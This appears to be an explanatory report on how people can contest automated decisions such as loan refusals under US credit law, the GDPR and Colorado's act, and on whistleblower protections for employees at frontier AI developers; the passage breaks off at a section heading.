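# Contesting automated AI decisions and protecting whistleblowers at AI developers

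## Two routes for correcting AI: appeals by those affected and reports by insiders

Banks, employers and government agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. When one of these systems is wrong or dangerous, the organisation that runs it is usually best placed to know, but may have reasons not to fix it. Two groups outside management can push for a correction: people affected by a decision can contest it, and people who work on a system can report what they have seen. Legislatures have written procedures for both, often with other industries in mind.

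### A refused loan and a risky release

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's scoring system uses her income, debts and credit history to estimate the probability that she will repay, and rejects her because the estimate is below a cut-off. She knows her own finances better than the bank does, but she does not know which facts went into the estimate, how much each one counted, or how close she came to the cut-off. Some of the facts may be false. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the example of a public record that belongs to somebody else with the same name. She is free to complain to the bank, a regulator or a newspaper, and would lose little but time by doing so, but she lacks evidence.

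Now suppose a researcher at a frontier developer tests a new model before its release. He finds that with a little jailbreaking (wording requests so as to slip past the safeguards) the model gives very effective help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. The company decides to release it anyway, and no law forbids that. A case much like this appears in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, to show a gap in California's general whistleblower statute, which protects only people who report a violation of some law or regulation. (A newer California law, SB 53, covers some reports of catastrophic danger.)

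The researcher has plenty of evidence but few people he can safely show it to. He can go to his manager, who may have approved the release. His confidentiality agreement and trade secret law restrict what he can tell anyone outside the company. Since 2016, a federal statute has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception doesn't cover him because he doesn't suspect a violation.

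If he speaks up, he could lose his job, his shares and, if he is a foreign national, his visa. Shares are a large part of what such people earn. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put equity at 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

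### What the terms cover

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or materially shapes through a score or recommendation. Laws differ in which of these decisions they cover. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the state's new act, says the act covers technology whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, so long as it materially influences the result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer reads an applicant's score and then assesses the application herself, Colorado's act may apply even though Article 22 may not.

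The bank's refusal is also an adverse decision, a decision that refuses, ends or worsens something a person sought or had. Contesting it means arguing that it was wrong and having the bank, or a higher authority, reconsider it.

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. The researcher becomes one if he reports his test results, but the law forbids punishing him for it only if his report is a protected disclosure. That depends on the report's subject, its recipient and whether he reasonably believes it is true. He may therefore be protected if he sends the results to a state attorney general but not if he sends them to a journalist. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, and it includes dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, punitive transfers and withheld promotions.

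### Explanation, recourse, contest and compensation

The loan applicant could want any of four things from the bank, and the bank can give her one while appearing to give her another. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 90 per cent, and the system put hers at 86 per cent.

With an explanation, she learns that the bank refused her because her credit card balances lowered the estimate. With recourse, she learns what to change before applying again, such as paying off $3,000. Software usually generates such advice from counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the data that would have changed the answer. A contest is about whether the refusal was wrong on the day the bank made it. Compensation is money for the harm that a wrong refusal did, such as the extra interest she paid on a loan elsewhere.

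People most often confuse recourse with contest. Recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was correct, while a contest starts from the suspicion that it was not. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative, while a contest is adversarial. The bank may prefer that the applicant never finds the error, since finding it could damage trust or expose the bank to liability. The applicant also needs different information for each. Advice has to concern things she can change, such as her debts, while a complaint of discrimination concerns things she mostly cannot, such as her race. If the system would have approved the same application from a white applicant, she needs to know that, and advice about her card balances will not reveal it.

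It helps to be exact about what "wrong" means here. Freiesleben and colleagues write *x* for the applicant's true data and *p(x)* for the true probability that somebody with those data repays. The bank has neither. It has the data in its files, *x̃*, and its model's estimate, *p̂*, and it lends when *p̂(x̃)* exceeds its cut-off *τ*, here 0.9. The refusal is epistemically wrong if *p(x)* was above *τ* all along, because the bank has then failed to apply its own standard. It is normatively wrong if she would in fact have repaid, whatever her data suggested. Nobody can observe repayment on the day of the decision, so she has to argue from evidence, and the paper identifies three kinds that it considers good enough to reverse a refusal:

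- The bank's data are false, and the correct data would take her over the cut-off.
- The model ignores some relevant fact, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, that would change the answer if the bank counted it.
- Equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the bank builds 100 models by the same process and 40 of them would approve the loan. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 models have it wrong, so a model picked at random from the hundred has at least a 40 per cent chance of misjudging her.

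False data and missing facts look like sound reasons to reverse a refusal. Disagreement among models seems a weaker reason than the paper suggests. Sixty of the hundred models still refuse her, and the split shows that her case is close but not which decision is right. That is a good reason for a person to look at her file again, but perhaps not to reverse the refusal.

Compensation usually has a separate legal basis from the right to contest a decision. The GDPR covers contesting decisions in Article 22 and compensation in Article 82. Colorado's act gives people a right to request human review and reconsideration but no new right to sue, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A loan applicant there might win her loan on review and still need another law to recover the money she lost while waiting.

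### Six questions for any procedure

Every procedure for appeals or reports has to settle six matters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, sort the provisions of a bill before the US Congress under similar headings, which apply equally well to appeals.

1. Who may use it? An appeal normally belongs to the person whom the decision concerns. Whistleblower laws vary more: some cover employees only, and others add contractors, former staff or outside testers. In at least 90 per cent of the cases behind *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. That makes employees the obvious priority, though outside organisations now test AI models before release, and a set of past cases may say little about them.

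2. About what? Colorado's act lists the fields it covers: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. For reports, the line that matters most runs between laws that protect only reports of a broken rule and laws that also protect reports of danger. Illinois's general whistleblower statute covers a good-faith report of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. The researcher's case turns on this.

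3. Before whom? The applicant might go back to the bank, to a regulator or to a court. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes three recipients for a worker's report: the employer, a government body and the public. Legislators have a reason to be choosy about recipients. If the law protected every disclosure about an AI model, LawAI warns, a company could obtain a rival's secrets simply by hiring away its staff.

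4. With what evidence? Huang and Grote separate the evidence that should be enough to start a review from the evidence that should be enough to overturn a decision. They set the bar for a review at a serious possibility of error. A whistleblower usually needs a reasonable belief, judged by what somebody with similar expertise would have believed in the same position. The researcher can turn out to be mistaken and keep his protection.

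5. Under what burden of proof? In a contest, the applicant generally has to find the error herself. A whistleblower has to connect the report to the punishment, which is hard when the employer offers another reason. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denies any link, and she rejects its stated reason. Some laws ease the task with a contributing-factor standard: the worker need only show that the report played some part, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

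6. With what remedy? A successful appeal can bring a fresh look, corrected data or a new decision. A whistleblower who proves retaliation typically gets the job back, or lost pay. Neither of those alters the model. For that, some agency has to have the power to act on the report, which Ganz and Koch regard as no less important than the protection.

Laws differ in how much detail they give about how to contest a decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies procedures for contesting decisions along two axes, one running from precise rules to general standards and the other from procedure alone to substantive rights. Article 22 of the GDPR is very general. It grants a right "to contest the decision" but does not specify who hears the challenge, how quickly, or by what test.

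### The shared problem of information

Appeals by those affected and reports by insiders respond to the same problem, that the organisation running an AI system holds the information needed to correct it. They therefore belong together, even though one looks like a matter for consumer lawyers and the other for employment lawyers. An applicant cannot inspect a bank's model, and a regulator is not much better placed to find out the results of a developer's safety tests. Ganz and Koch argue that this information gap is especially wide in AI, because the technology moves fast and few people outside the companies understand it. A right to contest can make the organisation give up information about one person's case, and whistleblower protection makes it safer for an insider to disclose information. Katyal (2018) observed in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that whistleblowing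 has proved particularly effective where one side knows far more than the other, as in corporate wrongdoing.

An appeal can begin only after an adverse decision, and it corrects that decision. An insider can report a problem before anyone is harmed, and the report can cover the whole system. Huang and Grote draw a related distinction between contesting a decision and justifying the use of a model at all. A model may perform equally well across every demographic group and still wrong one applicant, and a model that harms a group need not harm each member of it. An audit of the whole system could therefore miss the applicant's grievance, and her appeal could leave a general fault in the system uncorrected.

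The two routes partly overlap. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which deals with government AI, notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors across a system. If the applicant proves that the bank confused her with a namesake, the bank has reason to check its other files. A bank employee who noticed the same mix-up could report it before the bank received her application.

### The main laws

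Legislatures in the EU, the UK and four US states have passed the main laws on appeals or insider reports, along with broader AI safety rules that insiders can use to judge their employer's conduct. The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Its rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, start on 2 December 2027, according to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

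| Place | Law | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a right to contest solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| EU | AI Act, Annex III rules | Duties for high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU | Whistleblowing Directive | Protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human intervention and a right to contest significant, solely automated decisions | February 2026 |
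| UK | Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Protection for reporting crimes, breaches of legal duty and dangers to health or safety | July 1999 |
| California | Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protection for reporting violations of law | In force |
| California | SB 53 | Protection for certain employees who report catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Notice, data correction and human review after adverse decisions | 1 January 2027 |
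| New York | Labor Law, section 740 | Protection for reporting violations of law and public dangers | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports from large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Whistleblower Act | Protection for reporting violations of law and substantial, specific dangers | In force |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Protection for certain employees who report catastrophic risk | 1 January 2027 |

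## Giving reasons and correcting records: the model from credit law

American lenders scored applicants by formula long before the practice was called AI, and Congress began regulating credit refusals in the 1970s. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people dispute what is in their credit records. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Neither statute gives a refused applicant the right to a hearing or a second decision.

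There is a strong case for requiring only reasons and corrections. An applicant knows her own debts better than any reviewer does. If she learns which facts counted against her, she can spot a false one in minutes, and a clerk can check it against a lender's books. Nobody has to understand or debate the scoring model, so the lender keeps its trade secrets and the applicant doesn't need a lawyer. A correction can also do more good than a successful appeal, because once a credit bureau (a company that collects and sells records of people's borrowing) deletes a debt that isn't hers, every lender that later buys her file gets the right figure. Lenders have some reason to welcome corrections, since they lose business by turning away people who would repay. A hearing for every refused credit card would cost more than most of the cards are worth. But the argument depends on wrong refusals coming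 mostly from wrong data, and on applicants taking the trouble to check for errors.

### The lender's notice

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, writes Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must send either its specific reasons or a notice that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. An applicant who asks on the last day could wait four months after applying for the reasons. Very small lenders may do all of this orally.

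The reasons a lender gives must be specific and include the principal ones. It can't simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. But according to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary sets no number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender used a scoring system, it must disclose the factors that the system actually scored, even one such as "age of automobile" whose connection to repaying a loan may be unclear to the applicant.

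The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare a refused applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. If those people average 40 points for their level of debt, 35 for payment history and 20 for time in their job, and she gets 15, 33 and 18, her shortfalls are 25, 2 and 2, so the lender puts debt first. The lender may instead compare her with the average of all applicants, or use any method with substantially similar results.

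This works because a scorecard adds up separate points for each factor. In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A short time in a job, for example, may hardly matter for somebody with savings but matter a great deal for somebody without. The factors then have no fixed shortfalls to rank, so two reasonable methods can produce different "principal reasons" for the same refusal.

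### Disputing the credit file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the source of the data. If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute it. She has 60 days to ask for the copy. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the purpose of this notice as alerting people that negative information was behind the decision, while the Regulation B notice is meant to make the lender's reasoning transparent and guard against discrimination. Lenders can put both notices in one letter, but neither replaces the other. Under the CFPB's commentary, telling an applicant that her credit report counted against her does not count as giving a specific reason.

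The two laws also differ on who gets a notice. When a couple applies together, Regulation B lets the lender notify only the primary applicant. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice to each person whose report counted against them. The second rule is more useful for finding mistakes, since the false entry may be in the other partner's file.

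A dispute under the Act then goes as follows:

1. The applicant tells the bureau which entry is wrong. This is free. She can also complain directly to the furnisher, the company that supplied the entry.
2. Within five business days, the bureau must pass the dispute to the furnisher, along with the relevant information she sent.
3. The furnisher checks its records and reports back. The bureau has 30 days from receiving the dispute to finish, and up to 15 more if she sends further information in the meantime.
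4. If the entry proves inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must promptly correct or delete it. It must send her the result in writing within five business days of finishing.
5. If the furnisher stands by the entry, it normally stays. She can add a short statement of her side, which the bureau may limit to 100 words, or she can go to court.

The rule on unverifiable entries favors the applicant. She doesn't have to prove that she never took out a loan, which would be hard. If the furnisher has lost its paperwork or doesn't answer, the entry comes off her record. The weakness is that the furnisher checks its own records. If it attached the loan to the wrong person, a quick look at the same database will wrongly confirm the entry.

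A larger gap in the Act is that it covers reports from bureaux but not everything a lender knows. A borrower whose rent history counted against her can dispute it if a reporting company sold it to the bank, but this procedure does not apply if the bank took the history from its own accounts, as PYMNTS explains in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Colorado's new act goes further, at least where AI is involved. From January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and offer a way to correct it, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

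Neither federal statute requires the bank to reconsider her application. If she asks, the bureau must send the correction to any lender that received her report in the previous six months, but the lender can ignore it. The refusal stands even though her file has been corrected, and she has to reapply. The American model therefore gives her an explanation and a correction, but no way to contest the decision itself.

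### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB once took a firm line on AI. In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. In a later circular, the CFPB (2024) addressed the sample refusal letter in Regulation B, a checklist with entries such as "insufficient number of credit references provided". It said that lenders using complex models may not tick the closest box if that box does not accurately and specifically give the real reason.

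The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of other documents withdrawn the same day. One concerned how bureaux and furnishers should investigate disputes. Another, from 2021, warned bureaux against matching records to people by name alone, which can put one person's debt in the file of someone else with the same name.

The withdrawals have limited effect because the circulars interpreted a duty that already existed. The regulation still requires specific reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain, and the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors actually scored. A lender that picks the closest reason on a form instead of the actual one therefore takes the same legal risk as before, though it has less reason to expect CFPB enforcement.

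Changes to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The summary of the final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists amendments on three subjects, none of them adverse action notices. The most important amendment concerns disparate impact, the doctrine that a lending practice can be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, whatever the lender intended. The CFPB now reads the statute as forbidding only intentional discrimination. The notice requirement remains, but the notices are less useful to applicants. An applicant might learn that her employment record counted against her and suspect that it stands in for her race. (The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can do this.) Before July she could have argued under Regulation B that the effect was unjustified. Now she would have to show intent, and a notice listing four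 factors is very poor evidence of that.

Lenders follow the amended rule for now, but courts may still overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026. They did not ask for an injunction to stop the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

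### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR grants a similar pair of rights that apply well beyond credit. Under Article 15, people can get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month, and under Article 16 they can have false data corrected. For the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information that meant.

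The Court of Justice of the EU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's finances too weak. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, concisely and in terms an ordinary person can follow. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. It also held that the purpose of the explanation is to let people use their right to contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

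Dun & Bradstreet had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access to information in such cases. The Court rejected any such general rule. A company that objects must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. This seems a fair compromise in principle, but it weakens the argument that explanation and correction are inexpensive, because the customer must go through another proceeding before learning anything, in this case over €10 a month.

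Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that doesn't depend on full automation, so it can apply even when a loan officer signs the refusal. A person can ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" account of the system's role and the main points of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of nearly all the high-risk systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, if they significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, and it doesn't require the deployer to correct or reconsider anything.

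Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that these are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its own date appears not to have moved. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and until they apply there is arguably no high-risk system for anyone to ask about. A refused borrower could reply that the list in Annex III is enough by itself, but it is safer to assume that the right has practical force from 2 December 2027.

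Even then, it may not apply to older software. The Act largely exempts private companies' high-risk systems that were in service before the deadline, until someone significantly changes their design. SRD Rechtsanwälte note that this cut-off has also moved to the new date.

### Counterfactual explanations and a hidden error

When the Court of Justice referred to different data leading to a different result, it was in effect describing a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the method popular in 2017. Software starts with the data of an applicant the model refused and searches for the smallest change that would have led to approval. It then reports that change, for example that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more in income. The software only has to run the model repeatedly, so the lender doesn't have to disclose the model's inner workings.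 But somebody has to define "smallest", and it isn't obvious whether $100 less debt is a smaller change than another year in the same job.

Suppose a bank's only rule for loans is that an applicant's monthly debt payments may not exceed 43 per cent of monthly income. An applicant earns $5,000 a month, so her limit is $2,150. Her file shows payments of $2,300, or 46 per cent, so the bank refuses her. But $300 of that belongs to somebody else. She actually pays $2,000, or 40 per cent, so under the bank's own rule she should get the loan.

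The software uses only the data in her file. Its advice to cut her monthly payments by $150 is accurate on that data, because $2,300 less $150 is $2,150. If she follows it by paying off a car loan that costs her $150 a month, the bank will approve her. Her true ratio will then be 37 per cent, but she will have spent her savings to make up for a stranger's debt, which will still be in her file when she next applies for something.

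Other true statements would have served her better:

| What the bank could tell her | Would she find the error? |
|---|---|
| Your debts are too high for your income | Only if she goes on to check her file |
| Cut your monthly payments by $150 | No |
| Earn $349 more a month | No |
| Keep your monthly payments to $2,150 or less | Yes, if she adds up her bills |
| We counted payments of $2,300 | Yes, if she adds up her bills |
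| These are the debts we counted, with the lender and amount of each | Yes, and she would see which one is wrong |

The applicant can check advice phrased as a limit, because she can compare the limit with what she knows she pays. The same advice phrased as a change gives her nothing to check. If there were dozens of factors instead of one, the comparison would be much harder, and the list of debts would be even more valuable.

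### Do explanations supply grounds for a contest?

Wachter and her co-authors thought counterfactuals would help people contest a decision as well as plan for the next one. Two 2026 papers, which supplied definitions for the discussion of recourse above, argue that counterfactuals mostly don't help.

Huang and Grote consider the ways a decision can be wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal each one. Their example of a clerical error is Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual that stated the required ratio would alert her to the mistake. But such errors are random, so the software may not pick the fact that is false, and she might get advice about the size of her deposit instead.

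The statement "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is excellent evidence for a discrimination complaint. But many such statements are true of the applicant, and the employer chooses which one to give her. She may also need statements that change several characteristics at once. A model might still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

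A third problem is that a generally accurate model can be wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model flags as at risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him only if he already knows why the pattern doesn't fit.

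Freiesleben and colleagues make a more formal argument. They assume the applicant has a sound intuition about how lending should work, and ask what follows when an explanation conflicts with it. Suppose she believes that nearly identical people should get the same decision, and a counterfactual shows that someone nearly identical to her would have been approved. One of the two decisions is then wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. They prove similar results for two other popular tools, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates which way each factor pushes the model's output for people similar to the applicant. If it shows that asking for a bigger loan would improve her chances, the model's estimates are wrong for some people like her, but her own refusal may still be right. Anchors looks for a set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce the refusal, and a conflict there also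 proves only that the model misjudges someone like her. The researchers conclude that such a conflict is not enough to overturn a decision, since most models make some mistakes.

The proofs hold, but they set a demanding test, since evidence can be good without being conclusive. If one of two decisions is wrong and nothing favours either, the chance that the applicant's is the wrong one is about even. The same paper accepts disagreement among equally good models as grounds for reversal, although its formula never guarantees more than an even chance of error in that case. The intuition is a bigger problem, because any cut-off separates people who are nearly identical, and a counterfactual picks out someone just across it from the applicant. A borrower refused at 43.1 per cent can always be compared with a nearly identical one who got the loan at 43 per cent, and neither decision need be a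 mistake.

The best defense of explanations is that they only need to show the applicant where to look, or give the bank reason to look again. Huang and Grote ask no more than that of evidence at this stage. They would let applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to suggest good ones. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try different inputs. In the loan example, the applicant would enter $2,000 and see the refusal turn into an approval. If she also proved that the $300 isn't hers, the bank could hardly refuse her without doubting its own model. Both papers acknowledge risks. Enough questions could let somebody reconstruct the model or extract other people's data, and applicants who understand a model can game it.

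Credit law can be defended more simply, because it never relied on the explanation alone. A letter citing too much debt leads the applicant to check her file, where she can find the stranger's loan. Huang and Grote similarly conclude that the bank in Aisha's case should confirm its record with her directly and rerun the application if the record was wrong. This takes little effort and needs no theory of explanation. The objection in the two papers is therefore a more serious problem for the European approach, if companies take the Court of Justice's remark about different data as permission to send only a counterfactual.

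The reply cannot help an applicant whose file is accurate. Suppose she has signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the model cannot take into account. She will find nothing in her file to dispute, so she needs a person at the bank who will consider the contract and has the authority to change the decision.

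## Requiring a human to review the decision: the model from data protection law

A credit applicant who has signed a contract for a better job needs a person at the bank to read it. European data protection law entitles her to human review in some cases, and laws in Colorado and California will do so in others from January 2027.

Lending software works from a fixed list of facts. Its designers left the contract for a new job off the list because few applicants have one. They will have left off most other unusual circumstances too, since a model can't learn the effect of something that appears twice in a million files. A loan officer can read the contract, phone the new employer and lend against the new salary. She can also hear that the applicant missed payments last year while in hospital, and decide how much that matters.

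Human review can also make one person responsible for the refusal. If software refuses the applicant, the loan officer can blame the score, the risk department can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the cut-off that the bank chose. When one person has to answer for the decision, the applicant has somebody to persuade, and that person has a reason to examine the case carefully. Review also requires less of the technology than a right to an explanation does. If a competent person can read the file and form their own view, nobody has to work out why the model put the applicant's chance of repaying at 86 per cent.

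All of this assumes that the reviewer forms her own view even though she can see the model's answer. Researchers have tested this assumption repeatedly, and most of the results count against it.

### What Article 22 requires

A French statute of 1978 restricted decisions about people that were based on automated profiles. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995, which Article 22 of the GDPR has since replaced.

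1. The ban. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.
2. The exceptions. A company may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
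3. The safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a statute, that statute has to supply the safeguards.
4. Sensitive data. Even under an exception, the decision may not rest on data about such things as health, ethnicity or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

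The safeguards in the third paragraph are useful only in combination. The person who intervenes would see the same incomplete file unless the applicant could express her view and send in her contract, and sending it would be useless if nobody read it. The European data protection authorities described a proper review in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which the article itself doesn't do. They expect a reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision, and to thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including whatever the person has sent in.

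The weak point is that these safeguards apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank owes the applicant none of them if an employee takes part in each refusal. Under the same guidelines, token involvement does not count, and courts have sometimes enforced this. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud signals behind the deactivation of several drivers, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that this involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had to go to an appeal court to establish this, and an applicant can't tell how carefully a loan officer considered her case before signing the refusal.

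### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

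The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's step counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would have to but would lack the information. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

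As a result, a human signature at the bank is no longer enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions. The applicant can now ask SCHUFA for a human reviewer, but this remedy is limited because the reviewer can change only the score, and the loan depends on a contract with the bank. The phrase "draws strongly" is also vague. A score that decides nine refusals in ten presumably qualifies, while one that the bank weighs equally with income and savings may not.

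### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that is separate from the AI omnibus already in force. The new article would allow companies to make automated decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies, replacing the current wording, which gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

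The second change matters more. The Court already reads the existing article as a ban with exceptions, and the new wording would still forbid whatever falls outside them. But data protection authorities have interpreted "necessary" strictly, and a bank whose staff could assess applications themselves has trouble showing that it needs to fully automate the decision. Under the Commission's wording, the bank wouldn't have to show that. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues in *Beyond Simplification* that the test would become circular, because a company could build a service around automation and then cite that design as proof of necessity. This seems right. EDRi also warns that human intervention could become a formality, carried out late and with little time, information or authority. That danger is real, but it also exists under the present article, which leaves the reviewer's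 task just as undefined.

Member state governments, acting through the Council of the EU, have drafted a compromise. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes it as keeping the prohibition with limited exceptions. The compromise moves the point about contracts into a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The 22 June draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also keeps the right not to be subject to automated decisions in the article, and its recital adds that a company need not prove that only software could have made the decision. A recital guides how courts read an article but can't override it. Companies would therefore get most of what the Commission offered them, with somewhat more risk that a judge rules against them.

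The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports late changes on trade secrets and small companies but mentions none to Article 22, so the June wording has probably survived. Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, and the two institutions can't start negotiating until it does (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores amendments for their effect on privacy. The present Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

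### The British version

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. The general ban is gone, and a ban remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. When a British lender lets software refuse an applicant, it can now rely on almost any lawful ground for using her data, and no longer needs a contract, statute or consent.

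The lender must still tell the applicant about the decision, and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also says that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a test the European authorities had put in guidelines. It doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases qualify.

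British and EU law therefore offer much the same remedy to someone whom a bank has just refused. They differ on whether the software should have been deciding alone in the first place. The British approach gives up little if human review works well, but if review works badly, Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions was more valuable than its right to human review.

### Colorado's definition of a real review

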